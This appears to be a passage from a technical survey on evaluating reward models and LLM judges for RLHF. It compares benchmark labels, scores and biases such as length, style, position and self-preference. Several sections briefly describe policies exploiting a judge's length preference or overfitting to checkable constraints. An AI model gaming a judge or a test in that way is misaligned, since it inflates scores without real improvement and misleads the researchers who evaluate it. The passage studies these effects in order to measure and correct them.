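| Run a program that checks the answer | Coding questions in JudgeBench and RM-Bench; instruction following in RewardBench 2 | The program passes an answer that is poor in other ways |
| Compare with a reference answer | Exam questions in JudgeBench; math in RM-Bench | A right answer in an unexpected format fails |
| Plant an error | Chat in RM-Bench; part of RewardBench 2's factuality questions | Planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones |
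| Answer a slightly altered instruction | Much of LLMBar; RewardBench 2's Focus questions | The answer still suits the original instruction |
| Filter human preference data | LLMBar's Natural subset | The label depends on how the researchers read the instruction |

Tan and colleagues ran into the format problem, in which a right answer fails the check because of its layout. A pair containing such an answer can be useless to a judge, which may pick the "correct" answer by layout alone. The team therefore had GPT-4o-mini extract the solution from each answer and grade it regardless of format, and dropped answers on which it disagreed with the automatic checker.

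Malik and colleagues found that their factuality questions were hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers contained natural errors rather than planted ones. A reward model's score on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it will catch a policy's natural errors. Malik and colleagues still included planted errors because using only natural ones would have made the test set smaller.

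### RewardBench 2 and its labels

RewardBench 2 covers six domains. Except in Ties, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | The wrong answers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain natural or planted errors | Two language models agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a constraint added to the prompt | A program, then a manual check |
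| Math | 183 | Reach a wrong result | Models' majority answer, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Comply with a request that the rubric says to refuse | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different prompt | How the researchers generated the answer |
| Ties | 102 | Are wrong, on questions with several right answers | A manual check |

The labels for precise instruction following are among the most reliable. Malik and colleagues added constraints to real requests, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and used a program to check each answer. They took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, which keeps general quality about equal, because they couldn't say whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They also dropped constraints that spoil almost any answer, such as starting each word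 with the next letter of the alphabet.

The math prompts come from real users, so they have no answer key. Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of several models and treated the most common result as provisionally correct. Different models can make the same mistake, so the manual check of every item matters.

The factuality labels have weaker support. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Malik and colleagues combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. Errors that both models made could remain, and an evaluator that judged those items correctly would lose points.

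A label based on one model's verdict may also change with the wording of the question, which is another reason for caution. Claude had picked the labelled answer on every item that was kept, but it scored only 73.3% when Malik and colleagues later tested it as an evaluator on the finished subset. This time it had to either choose the best answer or rate each one from 1 to 10, with only partial credit if the right answer tied for the top rating. The different question and partial credit may explain much of the gap.

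The researchers checked the method behind the Focus labels in general, but not item by item. A model slightly rewrites the prompt, and answers to the rewritten prompt serve as the wrong answers. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer covers the bombings' environmental impact. That answer is clearly off topic, but a smaller rewrite could produce one that also suits the original question.

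"Objective" therefore covers labels with different kinds of support. Rerunning the program settles a dispute over a constraint label. Settling a dispute over a factual label requires searching for evidence, a step the two models may have got wrong. People can agree on all the facts behind a safety label and still reject the rubric. An average across domains hides these differences, so researchers should also report the score for each domain.

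### Scores on RewardBench 2

A test with three wrong answers is harder than a pairwise one. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong answer 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it ranks the right answer first out of four only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. If it always ranks the right answer either above all three wrong answers or below all three, the figure stays at 80%. Real models fall between these two cases.

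The table shows some of the leading scores from 2025. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of open reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on 26 million preference pairs. The other three rows show scores for general-purpose language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

| Evaluator | Precise instructions | Math | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
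| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 75.4 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model has the highest average score, but Gemini scores 12 points higher on math, so the average would mislead someone choosing a reward model to train a math tutor. The average also weights each domain equally, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The precise-instructions domain has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% there has a standard error of about four points.

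All four evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since, so the prompted judges' scores probably understate how well current judges would do. The low scores for precise instructions still matter, because a short program can check these constraints perfectly. Running that program is a better way to find out whether a policy obeys them than asking a judge.

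### Separating correctness from style

If a strong model writes the right answers and a weak one writes the wrong answers, a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. JudgeBench and RM-Bench address this differently.

In JudgeBench, GPT-4o wrote both answers in each of the 350 pairs, so the two answers are similar in style. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o's sampled answers included at least one right and one wrong. They reasoned that if a model can't answer a question consistently, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

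Tan and colleagues tested most models with a prompt that asked for a reference answer before a verdict. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 80.9% at its highest setting. O3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer reasoning models probably do better. The best reward model they tested scored 64.3%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series later reached 73.4%.

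The scores of reward models and prompted judges aren't directly comparable, because random guessing earns them different scores. Tan and colleagues show a judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and guessing would score 50%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with a simpler prompt as no better than random guessing, but it is about twice what a judge guessing independently would get.

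Models were about as good at judging these answers as at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two rates matched less closely within subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. So a model that can't do a task is a poor judge of whether RLHF has made a policy better at it, unless the judge has a reference answer.

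Taking all the answers from one model also has a drawback, because that model will probably look worse than its rivals when it judges them. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell by less than three points. Claude's score dropped because the new set contained questions on which Claude was unreliable.

RM-Bench measures the effect of style directly. Liu, Yao and colleagues start with two long, formatted answers, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then makes two more versions of each, one with the formatting removed and one short summary. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the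 three "hard" ones.

A reward model can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

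| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-4 Reward, 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR Instruct, 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first two models have almost the same average, but style affects the first much more. Its accuracy drops by 42 points from easy to hard, compared with 25 points for the second. SOLAR has the best hard score of the three, but it seems to get it by preferring plain answers, since it does worst when the right answer is the more elaborate one. A model that ignored style would have nearly equal scores in all three columns, so researchers should look at the gaps between columns as well as the hard score.

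By 2025, the best average scores on RM-Bench had risen above 80%, according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison. These averages can't show how much of the gain came from reward models being less swayed by style.

### Hard cases for an objective label

**Several equally good answers.** "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, so labeling one as the winner would be arbitrary. The Ties domain scores the whole set of answers instead. It combines two conditions: every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones.

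Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "violet" scores of 3.1 and 2.2, and the wrong answer "brown" 1.8. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because the margin between violet and brown (0.4) is smaller than the spread between red and violet (0.9). Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 0.9 predicts that people will prefer red to violet 71% of the time. RLHF against this reward model would push the policy towards always answering red, and would reduce variety more than it discouraged brown.

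A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and most automatic checkers look only at the answer. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench have up to ten options, and a program finds the chosen option by matching text. With ten options, a model that doesn't know the answer will guess right about one time in ten. Ten guesses would include at least one right answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and almost always some wrong ones, and a question with both qualifies for the set. The response labeled as better might then contain worse reasoning than the wrong one. A judge that preferred sound reasoning with a slip at the end would be marked wrong, even though many teachers would have the same preference. Researchers who care about reasoning need labels for the steps as well as the result.

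In RM-Bench's chat domain, short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while long, formatted wrong answers average 489. If the error concerns the point of the question, as with Schrödinger's cat, the short answer is better. If the error is one wrong date in the background to a detailed travel plan, many people would rather have the long answer and correct the date. RM-Bench always labels the correct answer as better, so some of the low hard scores in chat may reflect a reasonable preference. This explanation is much weaker for math, where the wrong answer gets the result wrong, and the top reward model's hard accuracy there was only 28%.

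One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The answer marked correct is a refusal that cites the risk of infection and scarring, and the three marked wrong all provide help. Someone who thinks the user will build the device anyway might prefer an answer with instructions on sterilising it. Facts about infection don't settle this disagreement, which is about what an assistant should do. Malik and colleagues tried to limit such disputes by leaving out some debated categories, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person.

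Their Safety items each combine one refusal, sometimes partial, with three answers that comply. A reward model that favoured every refusal would do well, and a policy trained on it might refuse harmless requests. To detect this, RM-Bench includes 157 alarming but harmless prompts, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, alongside 284 harmful ones. However, GPT-4o wrote the refusals to the harmful prompts and a small uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model could partly rely on differences in style.

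### Would an expert always prefer the correct answer?

Tan and colleagues defend objective labels by ranking three criteria. An answer must first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then match people's taste in style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2" because it is at least an attempt to answer the question. "Madrid" is better than both because it is also correct, even if its style is dull.

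Crowdworkers often depart from this ranking on difficult questions. They lack the time or knowledge to check a proof, so they may choose the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. An expert who had checked both answers would choose the correct one. On this view, an objective label reflects people's informed preferences better than their votes do. Arena's data offers some support, since graduate students who checked the answers favoured the stronger model more often than ordinary visitors did.

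The argument works well when correctness is the purpose of the request, as with a tax calculation or a program that has to run. It is weaker when correctness is one of several virtues, because an expert might accept a small error for a much more useful answer. Even judging instruction following can require taste. In one LLMBar example, the instruction is to make up a nickname. The preferred output asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves, while the other offers "Nickname". The label is defensible, but a user who wanted a quick joke could disagree with it.

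A more serious objection is that decidable pairs leave out most of what people ask for, such as the open-ended writing and brainstorming that dominated requests from InstructGPT's customers. For the chat domain of *RM-Bench*, for example, Liu, Yao and colleagues began with 805 general prompts and dropped 286 that had nothing to do with factual knowledge. They also removed prompts for which the right answer contained an error or the planted error hadn't worked. That left 129 prompts by one count in the paper and 183 by another, which is at most 23% of the original set.

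Selection also changes what the remaining prompts measure. A user may ask for a persuasive letter that mentions the correct rent, but only the rent is easy to check. If researchers keep the prompt and label responses only by whether the rent is correct, a reward model can score perfectly without being able to tell persuasive letters from unpersuasive ones.

Objective-preference test sets are useful for evaluating reward models for general assistants, but a low score is stronger evidence against a reward model than a high score is in its favour. A reward model that often prefers wrong calculations has a fault that matters wherever users need calculations. But a reward model can always prefer correct calculations and still reward bad cover letters.

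Liu, Zeng and colleagues take a less drastic approach than discarding undecidable pairs. They tag each pair in their training data for how objective and how controversial the preference is, and give human annotators guidelines that depend on these tags. Annotators must check factual claims with a search engine and check code by having a language model run it. A test set with the same tags would let researchers report results separately for firm and disputable labels while keeping requests that have no single right answer.

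### Fitting a narrow set of checkable instructions

A program that checks answers can also supply the reward for training, but the policy can then learn the particular checks instead of the general skill. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following from 2023, illustrates this risk. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check (*LIFT*, 2026). The constraints come in only 25 types (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026), including length limits, capitalization rules and required formats. IFEval stores no answer pairs. It tests policies directly by having a program check the answers they write.

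*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models that do well on such tests can also follow new constraints. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint, none of which appear in the accompanying training set. The paper found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and generalised poorly to others. Training models specifically to follow constraints helped, but IFBench remained difficult.

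In RLHF research, whether a test uses new types of constraint matters more than whether it uses new prompts. Suppose a policy is rewarded for keeping answers under 100 words. A test that asks for answers under 80 words has new prompts but the same type of constraint, so the policy may pass because it has learned to count words. Asking it to end every sentence with an emoji better tests whether it can follow an unfamiliar instruction. A large gain on IFEval with little change on IFBench would suggest that the new method taught the policy to satisfy familiar types of constraint but not unfamiliar ones.

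IFBench tests only constraints that a program can verify. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges that many constraints in real requests are hard to check, and that its own can seem contrived. For example, many people want a letter to sound firm without being rude, which a program can't easily check, and few need every sentence to end with an emoji. *LIFT* extends the range a little by adding constraints on what an answer must contain and constraints that apply to only part of it, such as a single paragraph. IFBench also comes with a training set in which programs compute the rewards, so developers can now train for this kind of test too. Researchers who use IFBench should say whether their policy's training included any of the tested constraint types.

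## Open-ended scoring by a model judge

Researchers who can't collect human votes on every checkpoint often have a language model judge the trained policy's open-ended answers. This resembles evaluation with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, but usually with a single prompt and no attempt to imitate disagreement between people.

### From answers to a score

MT-Bench is the oldest of three widely used benchmarks of this kind. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. Each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. The judge normally grades each of the model's 160 answers separately, and the model's score is the average grade. Zheng and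 colleagues warn that such grades can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

AlpacaEval uses the 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm's evaluation set. The tested model and a reference model (GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version) both answer each instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge outputs 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions, the win rate is 50%.

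Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in languages other than English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics whose prompts averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

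Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's response with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these judgments gives a win rate, and refitting it on random resamples gives a confidence interval. Testing one model cost about $20 in 2024.

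When questions have right and wrong answers, it helps to have the judge work out its own answer before grading. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten math questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With a plain prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem by itself but was misled by the answers it was grading.

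### The win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval's judge strongly favoured long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary answers. It won 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

They then estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. For a tested model m, a reference model b and an instruction x, they fitted this regression to the judge's preferences:

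log odds that the judge prefers m = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is how much longer m's answer is, s is the standard deviation of these length differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. In the third term, γ_x measures how hard the instruction is for the reference model, and the ψ values let that difficulty affect the two models differently.

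At equal length ΔL is zero, so the second term disappears:

length-controlled win rate = average over x of logistic((θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns log odds back into a probability.

For example, suppose the quality term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and m's answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the log odds are 0.21 and m wins 55% of the time. Without the length term, m wins only 40% of the time and ranks below the reference.

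With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for the improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The correction lowered the ranks of open models trained with RLHF the most. Dubois and colleagues note that one would expect this if developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

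Like Arena's style control, the correction removes credit for extra length even when the extra text is useful. The regression also estimates φ separately for each model, by comparing the judge's preferences on that model's longer and shorter answers. If an RLHF method makes almost every answer much longer than the reference model's, the regression has few answers of similar length to fit, and the corrected win rate is an extrapolation. Researchers can check it by prompting both models for answers of a fixed length and judging them again.

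### Ranking many models and comparing two versions

A correlation of 0.98 sounds like proof that a judge can replace human voters, but it mostly reflects easy comparisons. Spearman's formula for n models is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a judge ranked the 38 models correctly except that it swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on. It would get all 19 of those close comparisons wrong, but each model would be only one place off, so the correlation would be 1 − (6 × 38) / (38 × 1,443) = 0.996. RLHF researchers mostly make close comparisons, such as between two versions of a model trained with different loss functions.

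Li and colleagues therefore also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. They used 20 leading models from Arena in April 2024, which make 190 pairs.

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation with Arena | Separability | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 22.6% | 43 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 91.9% | 83.2% | 158 |
| Arena-Hard | 93.2% | 87.4% | 166 |

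MT-Bench's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings is only slightly lower than the other benchmarks', yet it can't confidently separate most pairs of models. Arena-Hard confidently separates 87.4% of pairs, but the 20 models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, so this is little evidence that it can separate two checkpoints. Its headline correlation of 98.6% comes from applying style control to both the judge's verdicts and Arena's votes on harder prompts.

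The choice of prompts affects separability too. Li and colleagues applied their selection method to WildChat and compared the result with 250 random prompts from the same dataset. The selected prompts had a separability of 86.7% and a correlation with Arena of 91.5%, compared with 75.6% and 45.5% for the random ones. But the selection favours technical work, and topics such as flirty texting scored too low to be included. A method that improved a policy's casual conversation could therefore show no gain on Arena-Hard.

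When a paper compares two versions of a policy, judging them directly against each other gives stronger evidence than comparing each with GPT-4. Suppose the new version is better by 0.2 in log odds, and the old one wins 20% of comparisons with GPT-4. In a direct comparison on 805 prompts, the new version would win about 55%, which is 2.8 standard errors above 50%. Against GPT-4, the win rate would rise only from 20% to 23.4%. If the two win rates were independent, that gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which could plausibly be due to chance.

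The indirect comparison may also give a different answer, because a judge's preferences can be circular. Version A can beat version B directly and still do worse against GPT-4. Neither comparison accounts for random variation between training runs. The confidence intervals apply only to one pair of checkpoints, and training again with a different random seed might reverse the result.

### Position, self-preference and length

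Some of a judge's biases largely cancel when two versions of the same policy compete, and others don't.

Position bias is the easiest to control. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each of MT-Bench's opening questions and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. These are 2023 models, and the answers were so similar that people couldn't always tell which was better. But checkpoints from the same training run also write similar answers. Showing both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes the bias, but many contradictions pull the win rate towards 50%.

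Self-preference is harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they considered their data too limited to show that the models favoured their own answers. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when it judged itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. But Mistral Large also scored the other models higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so not all of the gap is self-preference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

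A judge's bias toward a model family should benefit two versions of one policy about equally, unless only one version was trained on text or labels from that family. Combining judges from different developers helps. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena rose from 93.2% to 96.5%.

A judge's length and formatting biases can skew comparisons between models, because preference training often changes both the length and the formatting of answers. In a 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

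More recently, in *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers and two OpenAI models choose between legal documents. They tried to predict each evaluator's choices from surface features such as word count, readability and the number of headings. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Evaluator | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 |
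| Lawyers | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.75 |

Surface features predicted GPT-5.4's choices less well than they predicted the lawyers' choices, which suggests that stronger judges have become less easily swayed by appearance. They predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices best. A researcher who picks a small judge to save money may therefore get one that relies more on surface features, although the evidence comes from only one field and one pair of models.

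Statistical corrections for style can overcorrect. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for more detail, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version lost its advantage, scoring 39.8 to the ordinary version's 41.7. Asking for more markdown raised the uncorrected score by only 0.4 points, to 44.9, but style control lowered that version's score by 10 points, to 34.9.

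Researchers have even obtained high judge scores with replies that contained no useful information.

### Judge scores and ground-truth tests

A policy can get higher scores from a model judge without becoming more accurate or safer. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how often this happens, mostly using versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training.

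In one experiment, four model judges used a modified Arena-Hard prompt to rate five qualities as well as their overall preference. On average across the judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because a judge that formed one general impression and repeated it for most of the qualities would produce a similar pattern.

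They then ran a more direct experiment, in which they made the same change to every answer from the highest-scoring model and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes weren't equal in size, since a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence and a factual error may affect only one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model and may have failed to detect many of the errors. Still, reversing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score surprisingly little. A researcher using this judge could easily miss that a new method had made a policy less accurate.

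To measure substance directly, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. Its 152,380 items cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test three models before and after DPO, the kind of comparison RLHF research needs.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
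| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose for all three models, and more than doubled for two of them. Knowledge scores fell for all three by more than the half-point margin of error. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from chance. Magpie's five-point gain in safety is real, so at least one model improved in substance as its judge score rose. All three runs used the same preference dataset and 8-billion-parameter models, and other data might have preserved more knowledge.

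DPO on general preferences isn't meant to teach facts, so a model judge's higher scores may reflect clearer and fuller answers, which SOS-Bench can't detect. If so, the scores would support a claim that people will like the new policy better, but not the broader claims of better reasoning, accuracy or harmlessness that Feuer and colleagues found in abstracts, which researchers based mainly on judge scores.

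Feuer and colleagues also compared how different benchmarks rank eight leading models. Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests that mostly have known answers. Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the same two collections. So part of the gap between judges and ground truth may come from the human preferences that judges imitate. With only eight models, however, the true correlation behind the 0.40 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to almost 0.9.

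### One judge, two prompts

Researchers can also test the judge itself against checkable answers and human votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses both in a benchmark called PPE. In one part, each pair has a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The other part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena with visitors' votes. The researchers ran several judges on both parts, once with AlpacaEval's short prompt and once with Arena-Hard's, which has the judge write its own answer first.

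| Judge | Correctness, AlpacaEval prompt | Correctness, Arena-Hard prompt | Human votes, AlpacaEval prompt | Human votes, Arena-Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 68% | 65.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 63% | 62.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 63% | 65.3% | 64.3% |

The correctness figures measure how often the judge picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. The human-vote figures measure how often it picks the answer that an Arena visitor preferred. With the longer prompt, Claude improved by nine points on correctness and two on human votes. Llama became better at spotting correct answers and slightly worse at predicting votes.

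Almost all of Claude's gain in correctness came from questions whose answers it could work out. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 86% on math and from 66% to 81% on general knowledge, but only from 52% to 54% on code and from 57% to 58% on instruction following. Only about 16% of the Arena prompts involved math, so even a large improvement there would have a limited effect on agreement with voters. The noise ceiling also limits how well any judge can predict single votes.

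Researchers testing whether RLHF made a policy better at math should therefore choose a judge by its correctness score, or check the answers with a program. If they want to know whether visitors will prefer the policy, they should choose a judge by its agreement with votes. Changing a judge's prompt between two experiments can change the result even if the judge model stays the same.

The same table in PPE gives another reason to distrust rank correlations. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the correlation between Claude's ranking of 20 chatbots and the human ranking rose from 0.85 to 0.97, but its agreement with individual human votes rose by only two points. Most of a judge's random errors cancel out when averaged over thousands of pairs, so a judge can produce a nearly perfect ranking while disagreeing with a third of the votes.

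PPE also includes a simple baseline that judges answers by length. It picked the correct answer in only 46% of pairs overall and 31% of code pairs, both worse than guessing. Favoring long answers may help a judge predict votes, but it would make the judge less accurate on these questions.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and the judge awards or deducts points for each item. This seems sensible for work that has some checkable parts but no single right answer. For example, a legal memo should cite the relevant clause, and a rubric can ensure that the judge checks for it.

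Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with pairwise choices on 30 tasks from commercial law. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents of excellent, good or intermediate quality. Fifty-one lawyers evaluated the documents, using expert-written rubrics on some tasks and choosing between pairs on others. GPT-5.4 evaluated the same documents in both ways. The table shows how often each favoured the document written to the higher standard, with 50% expected by chance.

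| Evaluator | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |

Pairwise choices did better than rubrics and took lawyers a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric. The rubrics may have covered the wrong things. Documents of different quality received the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criteria. GPT-5.4 scored below chance with the rubrics because it deducted more points from the better documents, which cancelled out the extra points it had awarded them. It did much better without the deductions.

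The apparent advantage of pairwise choices may be due to length. The document written to the higher standard was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. Preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If extra length helps a document as much as a shortfall hurts it, the preference at equal length is halfway between these figures, at 57.0%. Length-controlled AlpacaEval also estimates the preference at equal length, but this experiment changes the length directly. The estimate is not much higher than the 54.2% for rubrics, although the 300 pairs weren't a random sample and the lawyers didn't score the lengthened documents with rubrics. Some of the longer rewrites may also have contained better analysis,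 in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds.

It is also uncertain whether the "excellent" documents were the best ones. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience preferred the higher standard 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years did so only 56% of the time. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers, so this difference may be due to chance, or Claude's idea of excellence may have appealed less to senior lawyers.

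A judge's agreement with experts can also be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini's pairwise choices ranked the three standards more like the lawyers did than GPT-5.4's choices did (average rank correlation of 0.61 versus 0.38). But surface features also predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices best, so it may have matched the lawyers partly because both favored longer documents.

Rubrics are still useful for finding out what changed. If a new RLHF method raises a policy's win rate, criterion scores can show whether its memos cite more of the relevant clauses or only have more headings. Before relying on a rubric, researchers should use it to score two checkpoints and count how many criteria ever give them different scores.

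Some researchers combine the two methods. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a judge that reads a list of criteria, decides which ones matter for the prompt, and gives a single verdict on a pair of answers. This is as easy as direct comparison, but a reader can't see how much weight each criterion received. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators write rubrics from reference answers, and a program or model scores the answers. The researchers keep a preference pair only if the scores differ clearly and a human check confirms the preference. The labels should be reliable, but as in other objective-preference sets, the filter removes close and disputed cases.

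### Stories, where no fact decides

Checklists help even less with fiction, because a story can meet every requirement and still be dull. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Reddit readers' votes. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories that people wrote for the same prompt, with the more upvoted story labelled as better.

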